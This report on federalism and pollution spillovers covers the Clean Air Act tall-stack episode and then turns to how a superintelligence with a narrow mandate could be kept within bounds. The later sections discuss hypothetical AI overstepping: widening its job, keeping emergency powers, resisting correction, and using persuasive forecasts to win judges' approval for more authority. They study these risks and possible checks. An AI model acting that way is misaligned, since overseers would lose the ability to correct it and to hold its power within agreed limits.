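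Sigman compared water quality at the same station before and after the state upstream took control, using about 500 stations and an index of five common pollutants. Water quality was 4 per cent lower when the upstream state had control. Because the policy changes in one state and the water is measured in another, a change in the downstream state's own economy or politics is unlikely to explain the result.

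The estimate is less secure than the Brazilian ones. It falls to 2 per cent, and is no longer statistically significant, if the index covers the whole year instead of only the summer. Where a river forms the border between two states, Sigman found water quality 6 per cent lower if at least one of them had control, but this result also weakened in a different version of the analysis.

Sigman put the environmental damage downstream at $17 million in 1983, not counting anything downstream states spent on extra cleaning. Another study valued the benefits of the Clean Water Act at $11 billion a year. So the spillover seems real but small, and Sigman thinks the advantages of state control, such as better local information, may outweigh it.

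These states were already subject to federal standards, but the standards left so much discretion that permit limits for sewage works of similar size could differ by several orders of magnitude. When Arkansas refused to impose some of the federal limits on its towns, the regional EPA office said its only remedy was to take back the whole programme, which it considered unrealistic. Brazil's counties likewise had to follow national and state minimum standards. In both countries, a higher government had authority over water pollution, but the spillover continued.

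### Taller chimneys

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the federal government much more power over air pollution. The EPA set nationwide limits on how much of each pollutant the air could contain, and each state had to write a plan for meeting them. Revesz (1996), in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, argues that these limits were a poor way to deal with spillovers. A state had to clean up pollution that harmed only its own residents, but it could meet the limits while sending a great deal of pollution to its neighbours.

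A tall chimney, or stack, makes this easy, because smoke released high up comes down farther away. The figures below are invented.

| Power station | Total pollution | Falls at home | Crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stack, no filter | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Tall stack, no filter | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Tall stack, filter that removes half | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A rule that allows no more than 40 units to fall at home forbids the short stack and permits the tall one. The rule might be part of a wider effort to cut pollution, which should reduce spillovers too, but the tall stack can outweigh that reduction. If the company halves its pollution and builds the tall stack, the neighbouring state receives 35 units instead of 20.

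At least fifteen states wrote plans that let companies meet the federal limits by building taller stacks. Under Georgia's formula, permitted sulphur dioxide emissions rose with the cube of a stack's height up to 300 feet, and with the square of the height above that. A company could emit eight times as much if it replaced a 100-foot stack with a 200-foot one, and four times as much if it replaced a 300-foot stack with a 600-foot one.

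Tall stacks were also cheap. Revesz cites a study from the early 1970s that put their cost at $4 to $10 per kilowatt of a power plant's capacity, compared with $60 to $130 for equipment that removes sulphur. Before 1970 a company had little reason to pay for a taller stack unless a regulator demanded it, but afterwards a tall stack could save it money.

A National Academies chapter reports that the Kingston power plant in Tennessee had nine stacks of 250 or 300 feet and needed temporary pollution controls on about 55 days a year. Its owner expected two 1,000-foot stacks to eliminate the need for them. In Utah, a copper company responded to the 1970 Act by building a 1,215-foot stack, according to Kennecott Groundbreakers, a history of the company. The tallest stack it replaced was 412 feet.

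Revesz reports that the United States had only two stacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeats these figures, but its own data suggest that the first is much too low. GAO found 284 such stacks at coal power plants in 2010. Its list of opening dates implies that about 41 of them were in use before 1970 and that another 160 opened between 1970 and 1985. Among the stacks that survived to 2010, the number in use therefore grew about fivefold over those years, while Revesz's figures imply a ninetyfold increase.

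Even a fivefold increase does not prove that the law was responsible, because power companies might have built many of these stacks anyway. The state plans are better evidence, since they explicitly rewarded height.

### Why downwind states kept losing

Congress tried to fix the problem in 1977. It limited how much credit a company could get for a tall stack, though it did not limit the height of the stack itself. It also let states petition the EPA about pollution from upwind. By 1996, no downwind state had ever won such a claim. Revesz blames the way the EPA and the courts applied the law:

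- The EPA would not predict the effects of pollution more than 50 km from its source.
- It ignored the way sulphur dioxide turns into other pollutants as it travels, which left acid rain largely outside the rules.
- When it reviewed a change to an upwind state's plan, it considered only the plants affected by that change. It dismissed contributions of 1.5 and 3 per cent as too small, although thirty plants that each contributed 3 per cent would together contribute 90 per cent.
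- It did nothing if the air downwind still met the federal limits. A single power plant in Indiana used up nearly half of the sulphur dioxide allowed under one limit in part of a Kentucky county, leaving less room for local industry to grow.

The Supreme Court let Congress regulate Roscoe Filburn's wheat by counting its effect together with that of other farmers' wheat. The EPA left upwind states alone partly by refusing to count their plants' emissions together, even though people downwind breathed the total.

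Revesz thinks the federal air limits make more sense as a response to a different worry, that states would weaken their rules to attract factories. He considers that worry mistaken, but if it was Congress's main concern, the limits did not fail at their own purpose. People had also cited spillovers to defend federal power, but that did not make the government use its power to control spillovers.

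### What changed after 1996

The failure did not last. In 1998 the EPA ordered 22 states and the District of Columbia to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions, which were helping to push ozone above the federal limit in other states. In 2005 it ordered 28 states and the District to cut sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides or both. In 2008 a federal court found serious flaws in the 2005 rule but left it in place until the EPA could replace it.

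These rules seem to have had an effect. GAO reports that the capacity of power plants with equipment to remove sulphur rose from about 87,000 megawatts in 1997 to 140,000 in 2008, and officials attributed much of the increase to federal rules on acid rain and cross-state pollution. Many plants also built new tall stacks after 2006, but mostly to replace old ones when they installed this equipment, so a tall stack was no longer a good sign that a company was avoiding pollution controls.

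The EPA issued its replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in 2014. The EPA set further limits in the Good Neighbor Plan of 2023, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan in June 2024 while lawsuits continued. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the plan.

Downwind states have therefore won real protection since Revesz wrote, but it has depended on the courts and on who runs the EPA. Who ran the agency also mattered earlier, since Revesz notes that it was more sympathetic to downwind states under President Carter than under President Reagan.

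### Limiting only what crosses the border

If a central government acts because one state's smoke harms people in the next, it can limit the smoke that crosses the border. It does not also need to decide how clean the upwind state's own air should be. Central protection for people in the upwind state needs a different argument, such as that every citizen has a right to clean air.

Revesz proposes a market that would follow this division closely. Plants would need permits for the amount by which they worsened the air in a downwind state, whether they were in that state or upwind of it. A plant with a tall stack near the border would need more permits than one whose smoke mostly stayed in its own state. Like a corrective tax, this would leave companies to decide how to reduce the harm. The acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990 was cruder, because it let plants trade sulphur dioxide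 permits nationwide. A Midwestern plant could buy permits from the West and send more pollution to the Northeast.

It is hard to control spillovers without also controlling some local effects. Experts told GAO that they could not isolate the effect of a smokestack's height, because the weather and the heat and speed of the smoke also matter. The later federal rules therefore concentrated on cutting total emissions in the upwind states, which also cleans those states' own air. Carbon dioxide emissions can't be divided into local and spillover parts, but a tax on them still lets each town decide where to put its power station.

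American and Brazilian experience is only a rough guide to other kinds of central authority. Revesz (2000), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, argues that central intervention should be assessed differently in the international community than in a federation. A world body might neglect spillovers because it could not enforce its rules, whereas the EPA had legal powers that it chose not to use.

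A far more capable authority could have traced sulphur well beyond 50 km, and would probably have foreseen that companies would build taller stacks. But the EPA did not need a better model to add up the effects of thirty plants. It had decided not to count their combined effect when reviewing a state's plan, and a more capable authority could decide the same.

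## Who draws the line when the decider is a superintelligence

When the EPA refused to add up the smoke from thirty power plants, downwind states could ask a court to overrule it. The judges knew less about air pollution than the agency did, but they could follow the arguments on both sides. Any limit on a central authority needs a judge who can do that. If a superintelligence reports a harm that nobody else can detect, it may be the only party able to judge whether the limit allows it to act.

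### How a narrow job grows

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether limits on a superintelligence would hold if it had a narrow job. Rost directs an organisation that studies how people could govern advanced AI. In Rost's test case, the system has authority only over listed tasks, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that countries keep their treaties. National and local governments keep all other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job.

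Rost follows the philosopher Andreas Follesdal in separating two reasons for subsidiarity. The first is allocation, the idea that each power should go to the lowest level that can use it effectively. The second is self-determination, the value of a community running its own affairs even if someone else would run them better. The first reason supports giving a superintelligence the jobs that governments cannot manage, but a system that outperforms every human institution at almost everything can always find another such job. Oates made a similar concession when he granted that a perfectly informed planner could set the right policy for every town. Only self-determination gives people a reason to turn down a better performer, and somebody has to enforce their refusal.

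Rost describes three ways in which the system's job could grow, with a different remedy for each. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| How the job grows | Example | Rost's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures hand over more powers because the system did well with the first ones | A country lets its treaty monitor run the power grid | A constitution that makes further transfers difficult |
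| The system exceeds its powers in a crisis, and people approve afterwards because it worked | It closes borders during a pandemic | Emergency rules agreed in advance |
| Nobody can say exactly where its field ends, and it finds links to other fields | A treaty on river water leads it to farming, and then to diet | An independent body to settle boundary disputes |

Gradual transfers are hard to criticise because each one is a democratic choice. Suppose a country has 40 local powers and a 5 per cent chance each year of handing over any given one. If it never takes any back, about half are gone after 14 years and all but about three after 50. If it also has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking back any transferred power, the share that stays local settles at 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. A strict constitution lowers the transfer rate, and periodic renewal can raise the return rate. Reversing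 the two rates would keep about 83 per cent of the powers local, but it would also delay transfers that people badly needed.

Rost considers the Roman dictator as a model for emergencies. The Senate appointed him for at most six months to protect the constitution but not to change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, and they could punish him for staying on. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from anyone, so it would return emergency powers only if its designers had built it to accept correction. Nobody has shown how to do that for a system capable enough to resist.

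Rost thinks better institutions might keep the system within its job, mainly through clear boundaries that an independent body enforces. Rost thinks two other problems need new political theory: how to justify decisions to people who cannot follow the reasons, and how people could control an agent that radically outperforms them.

The optimism about boundaries is hard to reconcile with another of Rost's arguments. A secretive central bank may still have to answer to a legislature, which can also replace its governor, so one check can fail while the others hold. With a superintelligence, these checks would fail together, because each requires overseers who can judge its work. A boundary court would need the same ability to decide whether river water affects diet in the way the system claims, though not to decide whether the word "diet" appears in the treaty.

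Rost suggests that several systems could check one another. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, goes further, proposing many small AI systems, each tied to one place or community. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* would give them resource caps, expiry dates and pacts not to expand, and would require fresh democratic authority for any change in scope. A national system would stay out of a city's affairs unless the city could not solve a problem itself. Someone would still have to decide whether the city could solve it, and the national system would probably have the best information.

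### A world parliament with the last word

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö would give final authority to a sovereign world government. In *Global Democracy* (2008), he argues that nation states cannot solve the problems of war, global justice and the environment, even by cooperating or sharing sovereignty. Ideally, an elected world body would hold this government responsible, he writes in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019).

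In the abstract of a 2024 seminar, Tännsjö suggests that a despotic world government might save humanity from global heating, with global democracy as a long-term goal. National democracies could continue under it but would lose their sovereignty. A national parliament could then run schools only as long as the world government allowed it, so the world government would in effect decide which issues were local.

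An elected world parliament would have an advantage as a judge because voters could remove it. But everyone in the world would be voting on whether a town's affairs were its own, which would put the town's residents in the position of Lagerspetz's 1,000 affected people among a million others. The tasks are also broad, since global justice could cover wages, taxes and schooling almost anywhere. Under a despotic government, nobody could vote on the limits of its authority.

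### A short list of tasks

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world government with only a few tasks. He distinguishes two versions of the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The Strict Principle of Harm lets a government act only against violence and theft. The Loose Principle also lets it act against indirect harms, such as cigarette advertisements that lead more people to smoke.

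Alexander thinks that hardly anyone would accept the strict version alone, but that the loose one revives all the old fights over how other people live. For example, someone could argue for banning private schools because some religious schools preach against gay people and their pupils might later commit hate crimes. Such arguments never end, so he prefers rules that make it unnecessary to settle them, such as freedom of religion, which lets Catholics and Protestants live together without agreeing on who is right.

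In Alexander's thought experiment, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago where like-minded people can found communities with almost any rules they choose. A central government, UniGov, has the tasks in the table. The last column is this report's addition and shows how an ambitious government could stretch each task.

| UniGov's task | What it does | How the task could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Ban war | Its army stops any community from invading another | It acts against schools that teach children to hate their neighbours |
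| Stop harm between communities | It forces communities to stop emitting carbon that threatens others | It forbids low taxes that lure businesses away |
| Block unwanted media | It stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want it | It searches travellers for forbidden books |
| Protect children's exit | It gives any child who wants to leave a free ticket, and makes all children take a class about the other communities | It decides that the rest of a school's teaching is brainwashing |
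| Tax opportunistic movers | It taxes people who use a community's expensive schools and then leave | It taxes anyone who moves somewhere cheaper |

Emitting carbon dioxide does not directly injure or rob anyone, so UniGov already needs more than the Strict Principle to act on it. If UniGov may act on externalities in general, it is following the Loose Principle. If it may act only on carbon, its limits come from a list of permitted targets rather than from either principle. Krier's framework state, which enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic acts, also relies on a short list to limit its power.

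In *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*, Muldoon describes how poorer towns can be harmed when people sort themselves into communities. Rich towns can pay teachers more, so better teachers leave the poor towns. Children there then have less chance of moving up, and those towns become harder to improve. A government with broad power over externalities could easily claim authority over this harm, and could end up setting every town's school budget to correct it.

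UniGov's tasks also conflict. A community that rejects modern technology may keep out televisions but must let in UniGov's teacher. Alexander admits he has no elegant solution for children, and he does not explain who would control UniGov or how anyone could appeal its decisions.

He hopes the freedom to leave would keep communities from becoming oppressive, since an oppressive one would lose its workers. But he doubts how well this would work, because Americans can already move to Canada or another state and few do so for political reasons. According to US figures Muldoon cites, about 10 per cent of people move each year, down from about 20 per cent in the 1960s, and only about a fifth of those who want to move do so. People who leave would also still be under UniGov, which governs every island.

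### Background rules

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considers a superintelligence that would mostly change the conditions people live in and leave the rest to them. He proposes that it should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree.

He thinks it should then choose a "small set of universal background rules" instead of managing individual lives. These would resemble laws of nature more than regulations, and people could learn them all. One of today's background rules is that everyone ages and dies, which he would like to change. He also suggests that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future, and should leave options open where it cannot predict what humanity will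 choose.

But Yudkowsky would not build the background rules in from the start, because he considers them guesses, and a wrong one could be hard to remove later. He rejects an AI that starts by serving each person's own wishes for a similar reason, since humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. He even comes to treat as optional the rule that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than steering toward one.

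Local choice is hard to protect because a limit on the system that nobody can change may be wrong forever, while one that the system can revise depends on what it concludes people would want. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the practices that people may one day see as a crime against humanity. If the system reached that conclusion, a town could lose its schools even if its residents voted to keep them.

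In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky explains why people might want rules even from an AI that could give them better results directly. Suppose an AI wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. If she earns e, she ends up with

first AI: max(e, 1,000,000)

second AI: e + 1,000,000.

Yudkowsky thinks the second AI interferes less, even though it gives her far more, because every dollar she earns still makes a difference. With the first AI, she would have had a million even if she had done nothing. Similarly, a superintelligence that brought every town's exam results up to the same level would make the choice of school pointless, but one that gave every town the same library would not.

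Yudkowsky prefers stable background rules because people can understand and use them. People do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they know gravity has no exceptions. A commenter replies that the rules people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. For example, a rule against cruelty to children needs someone to decide what is cruel, so it would bring back the judge that the background rules were supposed to replace.

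### Measuring a boundary

A judge could also ask whether an act crosses into someone else's domain, without asking how much harm it does. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) gives a cell membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence and a national border as examples of such boundaries. Critch thinks boundaries matter in bargaining because people need a safe place to return to if talks fail. Someone who has such a place can refuse a bad deal.

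In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world at time t into the inside of a living system Vₜ, the environment Eₜ, and a boundary with two parts. The environment mostly controls the passive part Pₜ, which works like the senses, and the inside mostly controls the active part Aₜ, through which the system acts. Infiltration at each step is then

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

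One measure of boundary violation is the extra information the environment gives about what a system will do next, once we know the present state of its inside and its boundary. This is zero if outsiders can influence the system only through what it perceives. Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. For example, when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA, each is following its own way of making decisions. Critch speculates that very different beings could agree to respect boundaries, because the idea does not depend on anyone's particular tastes.

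This handles the case of Prude, who hates what Lewd reads but encounters it only as news. But it would miss some of the most effective ways of controlling people. A superintelligence that knew which message would change each voter's mind could decide a town's election through what the voters saw and heard, without any infiltration.

The definition is also hard to apply. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports Demski's objection that this mathematics has trouble following things that move, such as a grasshopper that might hop either way. And boundaries lie inside one another, so when parents, a child and a town disagree about a school, each can appeal to a different boundary.

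### When remote effects become foreseeable

Greaves's answer to the woman who drives to buy milk was that her influence on who is born is as likely to do good as harm. Better prediction would weaken that answer. Let an effect have size v, for better or worse, and let a forecaster be right about its direction with probability a. The expected effect of an act that the forecaster recommends is then

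av − (1 − a)v = (2a − 1)v.

If the forecaster does no better than a coin toss, a is 0.5 and the expected effect is zero. If the forecaster is right 50.1 per cent of the time and the drive affects 1,000 lives, the expected effect is two lives. An advantage too small for anyone else to notice would make the drive a matter of life and death, and many more strangers could then claim an interest in it.

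Some effects will probably stay unpredictable. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the world a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Nobody is likely to trace one drive to a particular birth three centuries later. Averages over many people are easier to predict, so most new claims would probably concern things like schooling, diet and work. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving unpredictable choices open would protect fewer choices as prediction improved.

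The superintelligence might be the only one able to make these forecasts, so its own reports would enlarge its authority. Before letting it act, courts could require evidence that outsiders can check. That would keep its authority under a foreseeability limit from growing as fast as its knowledge, but it would make the system wait during a real disaster that only it could see coming.

A superintelligence could instead warn people and leave the decision to them. Rost describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. That arrangement requires judges who can still think for themselves. A judge who has learned that a system is nearly always right may find it hard to justify ignoring its advice, which then works much like an order.

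### A town without AI tutors

Suppose a town with 1,000 pupils votes to school its children without AI tutors, because most parents think children learn patience and friendship better from human teachers. A superintelligence objects that the vote harms people outside the town. It forecasts that each pupil will earn $1,000 a year less as an adult, and that a quarter of that loss will be tax revenue that would have benefited outsiders. Outsiders would lose $250,000 a year in total, or about 0.003 cents per person worldwide.

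Its other claims sound more serious. Tutoring would have given each pupil an extra one-in-ten-million chance of making a discovery that saves 100,000 lives, or ten expected lives saved across 1,000 pupils. Tutors would also have noticed dangerous pupils, so the vote adds a one-in-a-trillion chance that each pupil will grow up to kill all eight billion people, or another eight expected deaths. The numbers are hypothetical, but a system that looked for such effects could probably find some for any school policy.

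| Claimed harm to outsiders | What stops the claim | What could revive it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost taxes | The effect is tiny | Adding up every town that might do the same |
| Lost discoveries | Nobody owes the world a discovery, and outsiders cannot check the forecast | A forecaster with an excellent record |
| Higher pay for human teachers, which other towns must match | It is a price effect | Poor towns lose good teachers |
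| Badly informed voters | The pupils break no specific duty | A new legal duty to be well informed |
| A future attack | Inspectors can guard dangerous materials instead | The attack needs only ordinary materials |
| Outsiders' dislike of old-fashioned schools | It is a nosy preference | Concern for the pupils |

Weighing harms by their probability does not by itself defeat any of the claims about lives. It helps the town only if the forecasts are doubtful or include benefits as well as harms. There may well be benefits, since pupils with human teachers might think of things that pupils with similar AI tutors would all miss. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that the benefits and harms cancel out.

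Cooter and Siegel's test is more helpful. A town whose children learn less bears most of the loss itself, so it has a reason to teach them well whatever other towns do. The necessity condition in European law also leaves the decision with the town if the aim is for children to read, write and calculate, since human teachers can achieve that. But if the aim is for every child to have the best teaching available anywhere, no town can achieve it without the superintelligence's help.

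The pupils have a better claim than the outsiders. They did not vote, most are too young to leave, and they are the ones who suffer if the town teaches them badly. Like the children whose parents beat them, they have a complaint of their own, which limits on spillovers do not address.

Mill wanted the state to make sure every child got an education, and to check this through public examinations on matters of fact, while leaving parents free to choose how their children were taught. An outside authority could similarly require the town's pupils to pass a reading test without requiring the town to use AI tutors. But if the superintelligence set the pass mark, it could raise the mark until only pupils with AI tutors passed.

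### A list, a judge and a burden of proof

A closed list of powers would settle most of the town's case quickly. If the list covers only weapons of mass destruction, greenhouse gases and the right to leave, a human judge can see without checking any forecasts that schooling is not on it. The main attraction of limits based on the kind of act, rather than the size of its effects, is that people far less capable than the system can apply them.

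The claim about a future attack would test the list, because the system could classify watching pupils as weapons control. It would help if the list named permitted methods as well as aims. A power to inspect laboratories and companies that make DNA does not extend to classrooms, while a power to prevent pandemics might. But someone may create a danger that none of the listed methods can stop, and people would then have to add a power, preferably one that expired unless they renewed it.

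Outside judges could settle disputes about what the list means, as long as the system did not choose them or control their information. Disputes about facts would be harder to settle. The judges could ask a second AI system to check the first. If each system misjudges one claim in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one claim in a hundred. But if the systems share data and training methods, their errors could overlap so much that both are wrong about nearly one claim in ten.

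Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a single tolerant person who would review the future the superintelligence had planned and could stop it. He points out that an American from 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000, including the absence of slavery, so the judge could block moral progress. That danger is smaller when the judge can only stop outsiders from overruling a town, because other towns remain free to change.

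A burden of proof would let the town keep its schools unless the superintelligence proved its case. This helps when the evidence is weak, provided that the burden stays on the centre, which has not always happened in European practice. It helps less when the centre is very persuasive. Suppose one in ten of its claims for more power is justified, and judges accept 80 per cent of justified claims and 20 per cent of unjustified ones. About 31 per cent of the claims they accept are then justified. If the centre's persuasiveness leads judges to accept 99 per cent of justified claims and 90 per cent of unjustified ones, the figure falls to about 11 per cent, so a judge's acceptance is very weak evidence that a claim is justified.

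Judges could therefore demand results instead of arguments. The superintelligence could publish its forecasts for a hundred towns that use AI tutors and a hundred that don't, and people outside its control could compare the forecasts with what happened. They would have to choose the measures themselves, because Rost warns that a far more capable agent could shape the measures people use to judge it. A fair test might take ten years, and most of the pupils in the original dispute would have left school by then.
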